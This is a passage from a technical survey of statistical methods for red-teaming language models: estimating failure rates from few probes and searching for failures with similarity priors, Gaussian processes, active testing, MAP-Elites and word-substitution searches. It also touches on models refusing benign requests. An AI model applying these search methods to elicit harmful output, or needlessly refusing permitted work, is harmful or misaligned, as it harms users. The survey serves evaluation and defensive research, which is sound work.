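In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) get their guesses from a cheaper model instead of a graph. The cheaper model answers every question ten times. They put a question in a base stratum if all ten answers mean the same thing, and divide the rest into four equal strata by semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings.

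Liu and colleagues allocate labels using √(a_h(1 − a_h)) + 0.75 in place of σ_h, where a_h is the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one. The square root is never more than 0.5, so the least certain stratum gets at most 1.67 times as many labels per question as the most certain. This limits the loss of accuracy if the cheaper model is a poor guide to σ_h.

"Estimating Language Model Failure Rates from Few Probes with Graph-Smoothness Priors" tests its method on a cleaned version of MMLU, a set of academic questions, with a small Qwen model as the guide to a larger one. Averaged over five budgets, the mean squared error was 91.4% of random sampling's with proportional allocation, 83.7% with the paper's method, and 82.8% with true Neyman allocation, which needs every label in advance. At 100 labels, the paper's method had a lower error than true Neyman allocation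 (80.7% versus 85.7%), so differences of a few points at a single budget are probably simulation noise.

Across four benchmarks, the method needed 15–28% fewer labels than random sampling to reach the same precision, and 22.9% fewer on average. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for any strata and any allocation that gives each stratum at least one label. A red team could therefore use clusters from its graph without first checking that they relate to failures. However, all four benchmarks have answers that software can check, and none measures harmful behaviour.

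### Bayesian quadrature

A Gaussian process can use all the similarities between prompts in different groups, which stratification ignores. The team averages the posterior mean over the whole pool, a method called Bayesian quadrature. Google DeepMind's ProEval combines this method with choosing prompts that reduce variance.

Huang and colleagues tried three sources of similarity:

- **Other models' scores.** Two prompts are similar if the same models tend to fail both. The covariance comes straight from a table of earlier results on the same prompts, and the prior mean for a prompt is the share of the other models that failed it.
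- **Raw text.** Two prompts are similar if their embeddings are close. This is the nearest equivalent to an embedding graph.
- **Tuned text.** A small neural network adjusts the embeddings so that they better predict earlier models' results.

The main experiment estimated the error rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash on nine benchmarks, using 1% of each, or 7 to 20 probes. Four of the benchmarks (DICES, DIVE, Jigsaw and ToxicChat) concern safety, but they test whether the model's safety labels agree with human labels, not whether it gives harmful answers. The table shows the absolute errors in percentage points. The last column is for the case where the method had no earlier results from any model on the benchmark.

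| Benchmark | Random sampling | Other models' scores | Raw text | Tuned text | Raw text, new benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 10.0 | 6.7 | 17.8 | 25.3 | 26.0 |
| DIVE | 10.8 | 0.2 | 11.7 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| GQA | 5.2 | 1.6 | 17.7 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| GSM8K | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| Jigsaw | 5.3 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| MMLU (law) | 6.3 | 0.6 | 8.0 | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| StrategyQA | 6.2 | 1.1 | 12.8 | 2.2 | 13.4 |
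| SVAMP | 6.5 | 0.5 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 8.3 |
| ToxicChat | 6.4 | 0.2 | 12.5 | 9.9 | 0.3 |
| Average | 6.7 | 1.5 | 10.6 | 7.3 | 7.1 |

The ProEval variant that uses other models' scores beat random sampling on all nine benchmarks. The raw-text variant did so on only two and the tuned-text variant on four, though raw text did so on six when the benchmark was new. Huang and colleagues write that ProEval's variants consistently beat all the baselines, but this is true only of the variant that uses other models' scores.

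Each ProEval figure comes from a single run, while each random-sampling figure is an average of five. A few large misses raise the average error, so a single run of an equally accurate method would have an error below that average about 57% of the time. ProEval's six wins out of nine are therefore roughly what we would expect from a method no better than random sampling.

But Gemini 2.5 Flash is an unusually bad case for raw text. Huang and colleagues also report results for 15 other models, for 140 comparisons in total. Using other models' scores beat random sampling in 116 of them, using raw text in 94, and using tuned text in 92. A method only as accurate as random sampling would win about 80. So text similarity seems to help a little, but some of the advantage probably comes from the prior mean, which even the raw-text version took from other models' results in these tests.

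The error also depends on the embedding. With 50 probes on StrategyQA, the raw-text version's error ranged from 4.3 points with Google's embedding model to 9.0 with a small open one. The best embedding only matched random sampling, which would be off by about 4.3 points on average with 50 probes, since Gemini fails about 17% of those questions.

### Why other models' scores work so well

Cutting the average error from 6.7 points to 1.5 is a large gain, since random sampling would need about 19 times as many probes to match it. Most of the gain comes from using other models' earlier scores rather than from how the prompts are chosen. When ProEval used those scores but picked prompts at random, the average error was 2.7 points.

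Huang and colleagues also report that this version often gets within one point of the true error rate after one or two probes. One or two yes-or-no results contain little information, so the estimate must have been nearly right before the test began. In effect, the method predicts that a new model will fail about as often as similar models did.

The tiny budgets also make random sampling look worse than it would in an ordinary test. For SVAMP, 1% is seven probes, so the observed failure rate can only be 0%, 14%, 29% and so on. Gemini's true error rate on SVAMP is about 4%, so even the closest possible estimate, 0%, is off by about four points.

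Using other models' scores can also make the estimate worse, which researchers call negative transfer. For Gemma 3 12B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, ProEval's estimate using other models' scores was off by 29.8 points, compared with 6.3 for random sampling. The other models mostly did better than Gemma on those problems. In another test on GSM8K, Huang and colleagues built the prior from two earlier models at a time, and a bad pair gave up to 100 times the error of a good one.

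As a safeguard, ProEval groups models by their results on other benchmarks and uses only those in the same group as the new model. If the group contains fewer than three models, ProEval gives no estimate. This happened in 17 of 78 tests, and the average error on the other 61 was 2.7 points. But using every other model, regardless of group, gave an average error of 2.8 points over all 78 tests. Using only models in the same group and always giving an estimate raised the average error to 3.9 points.

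A red team should be especially careful here because developers change safety training between releases. A new model may refuse requests that its predecessors answered, or answer requests that they refused.

### What the unbiasedness theorem assumes

Huang and colleagues prove that their estimator is unbiased when it learns the prior from other models' scores. The proof assumes that:

- the new model's failure rates and those of the earlier models are all random draws from the same Gaussian process, with Gaussian noise;
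- every earlier model answered the same prompts;
- there are many more earlier models than probes of the new one.

In this theorem, "unbiased" also means only that the estimate equals, on average, the one the team would have calculated if it had known the true prior. The estimate can still differ, on average over repeated tests, from the new model's true failure rate. The result for Gemma is consistent with the theorem because a prior that is right about models in general can be badly wrong about one of them.

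The experiments don't meet the third assumption. They used at most 15 earlier models and, on eight of the nine benchmarks, at least 13 probes. The theorem's error bound can't be used on those eight benchmarks either, because its formula divides by the number of earlier models minus the number of probes minus two, which is zero or negative there.

### Weighting the results

Active testing uses predictions to choose prompts but not to fill in missing results. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method for ordinary machine-learning models. A team using it selects each prompt at random, with higher probabilities for prompts on which it expects the model to fail, and then gives the results from those prompts less weight.

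In the simplest version, the team picks prompt i with probability q_i and divides the result by N q_i. The expected value is

sum over i of q_i × p_i / (N q_i) = (sum of p_i) / N,

which is the average failure rate whatever the q_i are, provided that none is zero for a prompt that can fail. The lowest variance comes from making q_i proportional to √p_i.

Kossen and colleagues never test the same item twice, so they need a slightly different weight. For the item chosen at step t out of T, it is

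v_t = 1 + (N − T)/(N − t) × [ 1/((N − t + 1) q_t) − 1 ],

where q_t is the probability with which the team chose that item from those remaining. If every remaining item was equally likely, the weight is 1. They also set a minimum selection probability so that no weight can become enormous.

On image classifiers, active testing needed between a quarter and a half as many labels as random sampling when its predictions came from an ensemble of networks. In another test, where the predictions came from the tested network's own uncertainty, it did worse than random sampling.

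*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen et al., 2025) applied the method to Llama 2 and Gemma 3 on text-classification tasks. A second language model, shown a few labelled examples, supplied the predictions. This model could be smaller than the one being tested, with 7 billion parameters rather than 70 billion. The squared error was typically 25–50% lower than with random sampling. The median reduction was 32%, equivalent to having about one and a half times as many labels.

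The clearest failure was on a set of film reviews, where the larger model guided its own testing. Berrada and colleagues traced the failure to wrong labels. Of the 45 reviews on which the model seemed to do worst, 75% were mislabeled, and removing the suspicious reviews solved the problem. A red team whose judge makes mistakes could have the same problem.

Liu and colleagues found that active testing with weights did no better than random sampling when models wrote out full answers. They attribute this to the weights. If the guide model is confident about a question that the tested model fails, active testing rarely selects that question, and when it does, that single result gets a very large weight. Stratification is less sensitive to this because every result in a stratum has the same weight.

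### Correcting the predictions

The difference estimator lets a team use predictions for the whole pool without having to trust them. The team predicts a failure rate for every prompt, probes a random sample, and calculates

(average prediction over the pool) + (average of result minus prediction over the sample).

If the predictions are too high, the results fall below them by the same amount on average, and the correction cancels the error.

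In the pool where 90% of prompts fail 2.5% of the time and 10% fail 52.5% of the time, a team that swaps the two failure rates in its predictions would predict an average of 47.5%, although the true average is 7.5%. Results would average 50 percentage points below the predictions in the large group and 50 points above them in the small group. The average correction would be −0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 50 = −40 points, which brings the estimate back to 7.5%.

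The bad predictions do cost precision. The variance of the difference estimator is

[ (average of p_i(1 − p_i)) + (variance of the prediction errors between prompts) ] / n.

The table compares the methods' standard errors, in percentage points, on this pool with 300 probes. All the methods are unbiased in both columns.

| Method | Correct predictions | Groups swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 1.52 | 1.52 |
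| Difference estimator | 1.25 | 2.14 |
| Difference estimator, half strength | 1.32 | 1.80 |
| Neyman allocation | 1.10 | 1.78 |
| Active testing with weights | 1.16 | 2.81 |

With the groups swapped, the difference estimator needs about twice as many probes as random sampling for the same precision, and active testing with weights needs more than three times as many. Uninformative predictions do less harm, and if they are the same for every prompt, the difference estimator gives exactly the same answer as random sampling.

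The half-strength version multiplies every prediction by λ = 1/2. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian et al., 2026) shows that the estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, and that the best λ reduces the variance by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the original estimate and the correction. The paper suggests λ = 1 for strong predictions and 1/2 for doubtful ones. Choosing λ from the results introduces a small bias that disappears as the sample grows.

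Ashouritaklimi and colleagues' full method combines the correction with active testing. It beat both random sampling and ordinary active testing on almost all of the regression and image datasets, though with λ = 1 it only matched random sampling on one image dataset. They also tested an estimator that relies entirely on predictions, as Bayesian quadrature does. It was sometimes the most accurate with very few labels, but it had no correction for bad predictions and fell behind as the number of labels grew. None of these tests involved a language model.

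A red team can use the posterior mean from its similarity graph as the predictions. If it corrects a prediction with a result that helped to produce it, the error will look too small, because the prediction will already have moved towards that result. Fitting the graph model to 100 probes and using the other 200 for the correction avoids this problem, but does no better than 300 random probes with no graph. Even with perfect predictions, 200 probes give a standard error of 1.53 points on this pool.

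Cross-fitting avoids this waste. The team divides its random probes into five equal parts, predicts the whole pool from four of them, and corrects those predictions with the fifth. It does this five times, using a different part for the correction each time, and averages the five estimates. Every probe contributes to the correction, and the estimate is still unbiased even if the graph is unrelated to failures.

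## How much does the prior help in finding failures?

A smoothness prior helps much more with finding failures than with estimating their average rate. In the earlier pool, the failure rate is 17.3% in the riskiest tenth of the prompts and 6.4% in the rest. Knowing which prompts are in the riskier group makes an estimate of the average from 300 probes only as precise as one from 312 probes without that knowledge. But a team that spends all 300 probes on the riskier group can expect to find 52 failures, compared with 22 or 23 from random probes. If the two rates are 52.5% and 2.5%, it can expect about 157, seven times as many as with random probes.

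The difference arises because an average has to include the safe prompts, while a search can stop probing them. The team also doesn't need to know in advance which group is risky, because one failure raises the estimates for its neighbours, and the team can probe those next.

The drawback of searching near known failures is that it often finds the same failure in slightly different words. Suppose 5,000 prompts form 100 groups of 50, and the model always fails on five of the groups and never on the rest. Random testing finds about 15 failures in 300 probes. A team that probes each group once finds all five bad groups in 100 probes, and if it uses the other 200 inside those groups, it finds 205 failures in total. The people who fix the model probably learn little from the last 200. The team might do better to look elsewhere, although it can't find an isolated failure by searching near other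 failures.

### What a known failure is worth

*SYNAPSE-G* (Tavakkol, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for this trade-off. Its method searches a large collection for rare items, such as abusive comments. A language model writes some examples, a similarity graph connects them to the real items, and a person or model labels the items nearby. A red team could start from prompts it already knows to fail.

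Suppose every prompt has d neighbours. A neighbour of one known failure fails with probability q₁, and a neighbour of two fails with probability q₂. Let h be the number of distinct prompts per known failure, counting the failure itself and its neighbours. If no two known failures share a neighbour, h is d + 1, and sharing makes it smaller. Starting from s known failures, a team that tests all the neighbours can expect a total of

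s × [ 1 + q₁(2h − d − 2) + q₂(d + 1 − h) ]

failures. The 1 is the known failure. The first bracket counts its unshared neighbours and the second counts the shared ones, each divided between two known failures. The formula assumes that known failures are never neighbours of each other and that no prompt is next to more than two of them.

The table uses 20 known failures with ten neighbours each, q₁ = 30% and q₂ = 51%.

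| Neighbours shared by two known failures | h | New prompts tested | New failures expected | Share that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Some | 8 | 140 | 55 | 39% |
| All | 6 | 100 | 51 | 51% |

The search succeeds more often when the known failures lie close together, but it finds more failures in total when they are scattered. The graph doesn't help find failures if q₁ is no higher than the pool's average failure rate.

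In one experiment, Tavakkol and colleagues searched 39,565 social media comments for the 2,598 that annotators had marked as targeting transgender people. They started from 19 synthetic examples and spread the labels through the whole graph in repeated rounds. Labelling 2.4% of the comments found 28.6% of the matches, so about 78% of the labelled comments were matches. Labelling 5% found 40.8%, but only about 31% of the additional comments labelled were matches.

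This task was easier than red teaming because embeddings represent the subject of a comment, whereas a failure also depends on the model. The graph may not have been necessary. A logistic regression on the same embeddings found more of the targets when it could score every comment in each round, though it also started with 19 known negatives. A red team could use this simpler classifier, since scoring a few thousand prompts takes almost no compute.

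### Searching a fixed pool

A fixed pool gives the cleanest test of the prior, because every method chooses from the same prompts. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced Bayesian red teaming, which fits a Gaussian process to the results so far and uses it to choose the next prompts. The main target was BlenderBot-3B, an early chatbot. A classifier scored each exchange from −1 to 1 for offensiveness, and any score above zero counted as a failure.

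The search starts with 50 random prompts. The Gaussian process then predicts the score of every other prompt from its embedding, and the program selects ten at a time. It looks for high values of

score − λ × Self-BLEU,

where Self-BLEU measures how much wording a prompt shares with the failures already found. The selection rule, expected improvement, is the average amount by which a prompt would beat the best earlier result. Lee and colleagues cap the earlier scores at zero in this comparison, so a new failure doesn't have to be more offensive than the old ones to count as an improvement. After each batch, the program raises λ by 1% if the failures are too repetitive and lowers it if they are more varied than necessary. It also avoids putting prompts with strongly correlated predictions in the same batch.

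The continuous score has a big advantage over a yes-or-no verdict because it shows which prompts came closest to failing, even when none failed. At a failure rate of 0.8%, 50 random probes contain no failures about two times in three.

The table shows the percentage of 20,000 probes that produced a failure. "Most offensive first" ranks prompts by the classifier's score for the prompt, without using the chatbot's responses. The last column is an estimate from the pool sizes and the random failure rates.

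| Pool | Prompts | Random | Most offensive first | Gaussian process | Gaussian process with prompt score | Share of the pool's failures found by the plain Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions written by Bloom | 1,000,000 | 0.8 | 7.8 | 10.3 | 12.4 | 26% |
| Questions written by OPT-66B | 500,000 | 4.2 | 41.5 | 11.4 | 52.5 | 11% |
| ConvAI2 | 116,000 | 1.1 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 67% |
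| Empathetic Dialogues | 63,000 | 2.8 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 79% |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 63,000 | 25.2 | 57.2 | 50.2 | 57.5 | 63% |

The Gaussian process found 2 to 13 times as many failures as random selection, which is good evidence that BlenderBot's failures are smooth over the embeddings. The ratio is low on the smaller pools partly because the search was running out of failures to find.

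The prior looks less useful when compared with the simple rule of ranking by offensiveness. That rule found about as many failures as the plain Gaussian process on three pools and far more on the OPT questions. When the Gaussian process was also given the offensiveness scores, it found 59% and 27% more failures than the rule on the two machine-written pools, but at most 11% more on the others.

But a simple clue can also mislead. In a test on GPT-3, choosing the most toxic prompts produced toxic text 24.0% of the time, compared with 34.1% for random prompts. The Gaussian process that used the toxicity scores reached 59.1%, presumably because it could learn from the results how much weight to give the scores.

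ProEval uses a different rule. Huang and colleagues keep only the prompts that plausibly exceed a failure threshold τ, meaning those for which

posterior mean + β × posterior standard deviation ≥ τ,

and probe the one with the largest posterior variance. This favours unexplored parts of the suspected failure region over the prompt most likely to fail. In 100 probes of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the version using raw text embeddings found wrong answers to 48.0% of its StrategyQA questions, against 17.3% for random selection. On GSM8K it was 30.0% against 7.0%. Similarity between questions may not deserve all the credit, since the prior also draws on other models' results.

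These gains are similar to or larger than the lift of 2.31 from ranking by the number of failing neighbours on AIR-Bench, although that ranking was tested on the harder task of finding hidden failures.

### Who gets the credit when the search writes prompts?

A search of a fixed pool can find only the failures in that pool. ConvAI2 contains roughly 1,300 prompts that make BlenderBot fail, so no selection rule could succeed on more than about 6.4% of 20,000 probes. Lee and colleagues got a 44.0% success rate with a version that replaces up to three words in each prompt and uses a second Gaussian process to choose the replacements. On the other four pools, its success rate ranged from 39.1% to 70.8%.

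Most of the improvement on ConvAI2 must therefore come from creating new prompts. The prior may have helped select good edits, but none of the baselines used random edits, so the results don't show how much it helped.

Huang and colleagues included a control of this kind. Gemini 3 Pro wrote new questions for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the guided version, the Gaussian process selected benchmark questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash would probably fail, and Gemini 3 Pro had to find their common features and write harder questions. The control used the same instructions with random examples. A topic-aware version also assigned each new question a subject, using a bandit algorithm that favoured subjects with many failures or few tests. The diversity score combines the spread of topics with the spread of embeddings.

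| How Gemini 3 Pro wrote the questions | StrategyQA failures | StrategyQA diversity | GSM8K failures | GSM8K diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 30.3% | 0.64 | 7.3% | 0.69 |
| Random examples | 22.3% | 0.74 | 6.3% | 0.75 |
| Examples chosen by the Gaussian process | 40.3% | 0.71 | 27.7% | 0.73 |
| Chosen examples and an assigned topic | 26.0% | 0.74 | 31.3% | 0.73 |

Choosing the examples with the Gaussian process multiplied the failure rate by 1.8 on StrategyQA and 4.4 on GSM8K. These ratios may overstate the prior's contribution, because the instructions describe the examples as likely to make the target fail. That is false for most random examples and could mislead the generator. On StrategyQA, the generator did better with no examples than with random ones, and the topic-aware version did worse than the generator with no examples.

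The results are also noisy. Huang and colleagues describe ten runs of 100 questions, but all the failure rates in this comparison are multiples of a third of a percentage point, which suggests three runs. With three runs, the 10-point advantage over using no examples on StrategyQA would have a standard error of about 4 points.

Still, the baseline of 30.3% looks unusually high. The weaker Gemma 3 27B failed on only 20.5% of questions that the same generator wrote without examples. With five other generators, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on 6.5–15.1% of unguided StrategyQA questions and 23.8–39.8% of guided ones. The gain on GSM8K is even harder to attribute to a better generator. Guided questions from the weakest generator had a failure rate of 18.9%, compared with only 8.4% for unguided questions from the best generator.

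A search can also do well without any smoothness prior. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) divides prompts into a 25-by-25 grid by how indirect the request is and how much authority the user claims. The search algorithm, MAP-Elites, stores the prompt with the most harmful result in each cell. Without predicting results for untested cells, it repeatedly alters a stored prompt, tests the new version and keeps it if the result is more harmful than that of the prompt currently stored in its cell.

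With 15,000 queries to Llama-3-8B, MAP-Elites found failures in 370 of the 625 cells, compared with 30 for random prompts. Nearly all of this gain came from reaching more cells. MAP-Elites found failures in 94% of the cells it reached, and random prompts did so in 91%. Half of the alterations are designed to move a prompt along one of the two axes, so the generator seems to account for most of the gain.

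Munshi and colleagues argue that failures form extended regions rather than isolated points. Their maps are weak evidence for this, because each cell shows the worst result from many attempts. If the queries were spread evenly, each cell would get 24. Even if every attempt had the same independent 10% chance of failing, 92% of cells would then contain a failure, and the map would look like one large region. On GPT-OSS-20B the failing cells were mixed with safe ones, which could mean that failures are less smooth on that model or that some cells got more attempts.

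### Similar combinations of conditions

Similarity can also come from sources other than embeddings. *Revealing Interpretable Failure Modes of VLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2026) searches for combinations of conditions that make vision-language models, which take images as well as text, give unsafe or overcautious answers. A driving scene might combine fog, a cyclist and a red light. With 30 such concepts, there are about a billion combinations. The paper's system, Revelio, generates five scenes for each combination it tests and calls the combination a failure mode if the model gets at least 60% of them wrong.

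Revelio has two guided searches. The first, beam search, starts with single concepts, keeps the five best candidates at each stage (favouring ones that differ from each other) and adds another concept to each. The second uses half its budget on beam search, fits a Gaussian process to the results, and chooses the remaining combinations by Thompson sampling.

In this Gaussian process's prior, the covariance between two combinations grows with the number of concepts they share. This makes the model equivalent to a linear regression where each concept raises or lowers the failure rate by a fixed amount, so it can't represent interactions between concepts. Chaudhary and colleagues found large interactions. For example, an obstruction and a traffic cone together produced a failure rate of 5.7%, when their separate effects predicted 39.7%.

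For driving, each method tested 200 combinations on eight model configurations, and the Gaussian process with the simple prior found the most failure modes every time. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 27.0% of the combinations it tested were failure modes, compared with 24.0% for beam search and 5.0% for random selection. Across the eight configurations, it found 12–62% more failure modes than beam search, so beam search alone achieved most of the improvement over random selection. But beam search also assumes smoothness, because it relies on the idea that adding a concept to a bad combination will probably give another bad one.

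For indoor hazards, such as a child near broken glass, beam search found more failure modes than the Gaussian process in six of the eight configurations. However, many of these failures didn't recur when Chaudhary and colleagues retested the ten worst combinations from each search with 20 new scenes each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed an average of only 2% of the time on beam search's ten worst combinations, but 74.5% of the time on the Gaussian process's. The Gaussian process did better on this retest in seven of the eight configurations.

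Chance can't explain the Sonnet result, because a combination with a 2% failure rate would fail at least three of five tests only about once in 10,000 tries. Something else must have changed between the two rounds. Whatever the cause, a team that chose its search method by counting the original discoveries would have chosen the wrong one.

### Counting near-duplicates

A smoothness prior directs probes toward prompts similar to ones that have already failed, so the search tends to produce near-duplicates. The red-teaming studies above all measure diversity, but none directly counts how many different problems the search found.

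Lee and colleagues calculate Self-BLEU, which compares wording, on random sets of 100 failures. The plain Gaussian process scored slightly better than random selection on every pool, mostly because they set the diversity target just below the random baseline's score. The result does show that the extra failures weren't simply copies of one sentence, but two prompts can have few words in common and still expose the same weakness.

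ProEval's combined diversity score cannot exceed 0.75, because Huang and colleagues scale the embedding part to lie between 0 and 1, then halve it before averaging it with the topic part. Yet they describe scores of 0.90 or more as a sign of highly distinct failures. Questions written from examples scored 0.71 to 0.75, so close to the maximum that the score can hardly distinguish between the methods used to write them. For questions selected from the benchmarks, diversity was 0.54 and 0.55 with the Gaussian process and 0.59 with random selection, so the Gaussian process found several times as many failures with only slightly less diversity.

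Chaudhary and colleagues measure diversity as the average difference between pairs of failure modes, based on the concepts they share. This average can be high even when many of the failures are repeats. Ten unrelated failures, each in ten almost identical versions, would score about 0.91, because about 91% of the pairs would be unrelated. The Gaussian process scored between 0.67 and 0.90 for driving.

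The grid in *Manifold of Failure* limits repetition by storing only one prompt per cell. But the cells describe how someone asks, not what they ask for, so the same harmful request, framed in different ways, could fill hundreds of them.

A more useful count would include only failures that differ enough from every failure already counted. A team could decide how much difference is enough by having people judge whether pairs of failures need the same fix.

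The judge's mistakes can inflate the count too, because a search that maximises the judge's score will also find prompts that the judge wrongly scores highly. Lee and colleagues had people check 500 tests from the word-replacement search on ConvAI2. The judge, a classifier, had flagged 224 as failures, and people agreed with only 131 of those. People still found more offensive exchanges in this sample (186) than in the samples from two methods that generate prompts without a Gaussian process (48 each).

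### What the failures say about the average

The share of failures in a search is a poor guide to the average failure rate. On the Bloom questions, Lee and colleagues' plain Gaussian process had a success rate of 10.3%, while the pool average was about 0.8%. In Revelio's driving test, Gemini 3 Flash with minimal thinking failed 33.1% of the time under the guided search and 10.7% of the time on random combinations. Even the 10.7% isn't an estimate of the failure rate on real roads, where some combinations are much more common than others.

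Reweighting can't correct the bias in most of these samples, because a rule that always picks the highest-scoring prompt gives the other prompts no chance of being selected. In Bayesian red teaming, only the 50 initial random probes could support an unbiased estimate.

An unsuccessful search doesn't bound the failure rate either. Munshi and colleagues found no failures in 15,000 queries to GPT-5-Mini. If the queries had been random probes, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.02%, but their search method, MAP-Elites, doesn't draw prompts at random from any pool. The result also depends on their threshold, since they counted only scores above 0.50 as failures and GPT-5-Mini's highest score was exactly 0.50.

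## What happens when the graph encodes the wrong similarity?

Two prompts can have nearly the same wording and need opposite answers. A model should tell a parent which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, but it should refuse to tell someone which ones to mix to poison a neighbour. An embedding will probably put these requests close together because they share a subject. Suppose harmful answers and needless refusals both count as failures. A model that is too cautious about chemicals then fails on the parent's question but correctly refuses the poisoner's, and a model that is too permissive does the reverse. A failure on one prompt is therefore a reason to lower the estimated failure rate on the other, but a smoothness prior raises it.

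System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, show this trade-off for whole models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model helped with benign and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model compared, and refused malicious requests least often. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol both at handling unsafe requests safely and at avoiding needless refusals. Neither comparison looks at pairs of similar prompts, so we don't know how often a model makes opposite errors on the two prompts in a pair.

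A team can sometimes avoid the problem by smoothing refusal rates instead of failure rates. If the model reacts mainly to the subject, it refuses both requests about equally often, so refusal rates are smooth even though failure rates aren't. The team can then convert the estimated refusal rates to failure rates by counting refusals as failures on benign prompts and as successes on harmful ones. But if the model tells the two requests apart perfectly, it answers the benign one and refuses the harmful one, so the failure rates are smooth (both are zero) and the refusal rates are not.

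### The gain or loss from one probe

Richardson derives exactly how much a neighbour's result helps or hurts. A team starts with a prediction for every prompt, observes the error in one prediction, and adjusts another prediction by c times that error. If the errors average zero, the expected squared error of the adjusted prediction falls by

2cΣ − Vc²,

where Σ is the covariance between the two prompts' errors and V is the variance of the observed error, including noise. The best choice is c = Σ/V, which gives a reduction of Σ²/V. A coefficient more than twice as large as the best one does more harm than leaving the prediction alone.

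For example, suppose a third of prompts fail 60% of the time and the rest never fail. The average failure rate is 20% and the variance of the rates is 0.08. The team predicts 20% for two neighbours, then probes one of them once. The result has variance V = 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the prior assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two rates, then Σ = 0.04 and c = 0.25. A failure is 80 percentage points above the prediction, so it raises the neighbour's estimate by 20 points, to 40%. A pass lowers it to 15%. The table shows how this update changes the neighbour's expected squared error, which was 0.08 before the probe.

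| True correlation | Σ | Squared error after the probe | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.09 | +0.01 |
| −0.5 | −0.04 | 0.11 | +0.03 |

Treating unrelated prompts as similar loses as much accuracy as the prior gains when it is right, and treating opposite prompts as similar loses three times as much. These ratios hold for any V if c is the best coefficient for the assumed covariance. If the team knew the correlation was −0.5, it would use c = −0.25, so a failure would lower the neighbour's estimate to zero and a pass would raise it to 25%.

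Strongly opposite errors are possible only when failures are fairly common. Failure rates can't be negative, so the covariance between the rates of two prompts that both have an expected rate of m can't be lower than −m². With m = 1% and c = 0.25, an unrelated neighbour adds 0.0006 to the squared error, and a neighbour that is as opposite as possible adds only 0.00005 more. Irrelevant neighbours are therefore a bigger concern than opposite ones when testing a safe model.

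### Why the Laplacian can't represent opposites

With the standard Laplacian prior, no coefficient can be negative. Richardson's proof uses the precision matrix, which is A = L + εI up to a scale factor. Its diagonal entries are positive, and its other entries are zero or negative. Let S be the tested prompts and U the untested ones. If the results are exact, the coefficients that carry errors from S to U are

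−(A_UU)^(−1) A_US.

The entries of A_US are all zero or negative. A_UU can be written as D(I − B), where D is its diagonal and B has no negative entries and row sums below one. The inverse of A_UU is therefore (I + B + B² + …)D^(−1), which has no negative entries. The coefficients are the entries of −A_UU^(−1)A_US, so they are all zero or positive. This still holds when the results are noisy, because noise only adds positive numbers to the diagonal of A.

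Positive covariances don't guarantee nonnegative coefficients. In one of Richardson's examples, three items each have variance 1. The covariance is 0.5 between the first and second and between the second and third, and 0.1 between the first and third. If the results for the first two are exact, their coefficients in the estimate for the third are −0.2 and 0.6, respectively. So an embedding kernel can produce a negative coefficient, but here it only corrects for the overlap between the first two results.

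Richardson's alternative learns the relationship from earlier labelled data. It averages over four kinds of covariance: none, positive, negative, and a profile that can change sign with distance. The tests used eight public graphs of research papers, web pages, actors and Wikipedia articles, none of which involve language model failures. In each test, a logistic regression predicted which nodes belonged to some class, and the method then revealed 20 labels in a pool of up to 200 nodes.

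On the four graphs where the fitted distance profile had negative covariance between neighbours, the new method's squared error was 1–9% lower than that of a standard correction that assumes positive dependence, and the confidence intervals excluded zero. On the other four, its error ranged from practically equal to 9% higher. So learning the sign of the covariance seems to help where neighbours' errors are opposite.

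The new method also had a lower squared error than plain Laplacian smoothing on all eight graphs, but this is weaker evidence about signs. The biggest improvement, 24%, was on a graph where the new method used positive covariance, as Laplacian smoothing does. Richardson fixed the strength of the Laplacian smoothing, so it may have smoothed too much. On the same graph, Laplacian smoothing put slightly more of the relevant items at the top of its ranking than the new method did (45.0% against 44.7%), which suggests that inaccurate estimates can still rank items well.

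The sign of the covariance was hard to establish even with labelled examples. Three of the four graphs with negative covariance had only one training pool, and the preferred kind of covariance changed on six of the eight graphs when Richardson used one class per pool. A red team with only a handful of failures would find the sign even harder to establish.

### When a few results get lost in a large pool

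Even a graph that links the right prompts can give useless estimates. Nadler, Srebro and Zhou proved in *Statistical Analysis of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2009) that if the number of labels stays fixed while the pool grows, the plain Laplacian estimate becomes nearly constant, with a sharp spike at each labelled item.

This happens because narrow spikes have very little smoothness energy. In d dimensions, a spike of height 1 and width w has a slope of about 1/w over a volume proportional to w^d, so its energy is proportional to w^(d−2). Halving the width halves the energy in three dimensions but doubles it in one, so a one-dimensional estimate runs smoothly between labels instead.

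The theorem applies when the items are random draws from a smooth distribution in two or more dimensions, and the connection distance shrinks slowly as the pool grows. If that distance stays fixed, even one-dimensional data have the problem. Nadler and colleagues also show that the problem persists when the estimate doesn't have to match the labels exactly.

For a red team, the effect could look like this. A pool has two equal groups, and the model always fails in one and never in the other. Every prompt has 20 edges of weight one, arranged at random within the groups, except that 1% of edges cross between them. The team knows the exact failure rates of the prompts it has tested, half of them in each group. Treating the graph as an electrical circuit gives these rough estimates for the untested prompts:

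| Prompts in the pool | Prompts tested | Estimate in the safe group | Estimate in the failing group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 45% | 55% |
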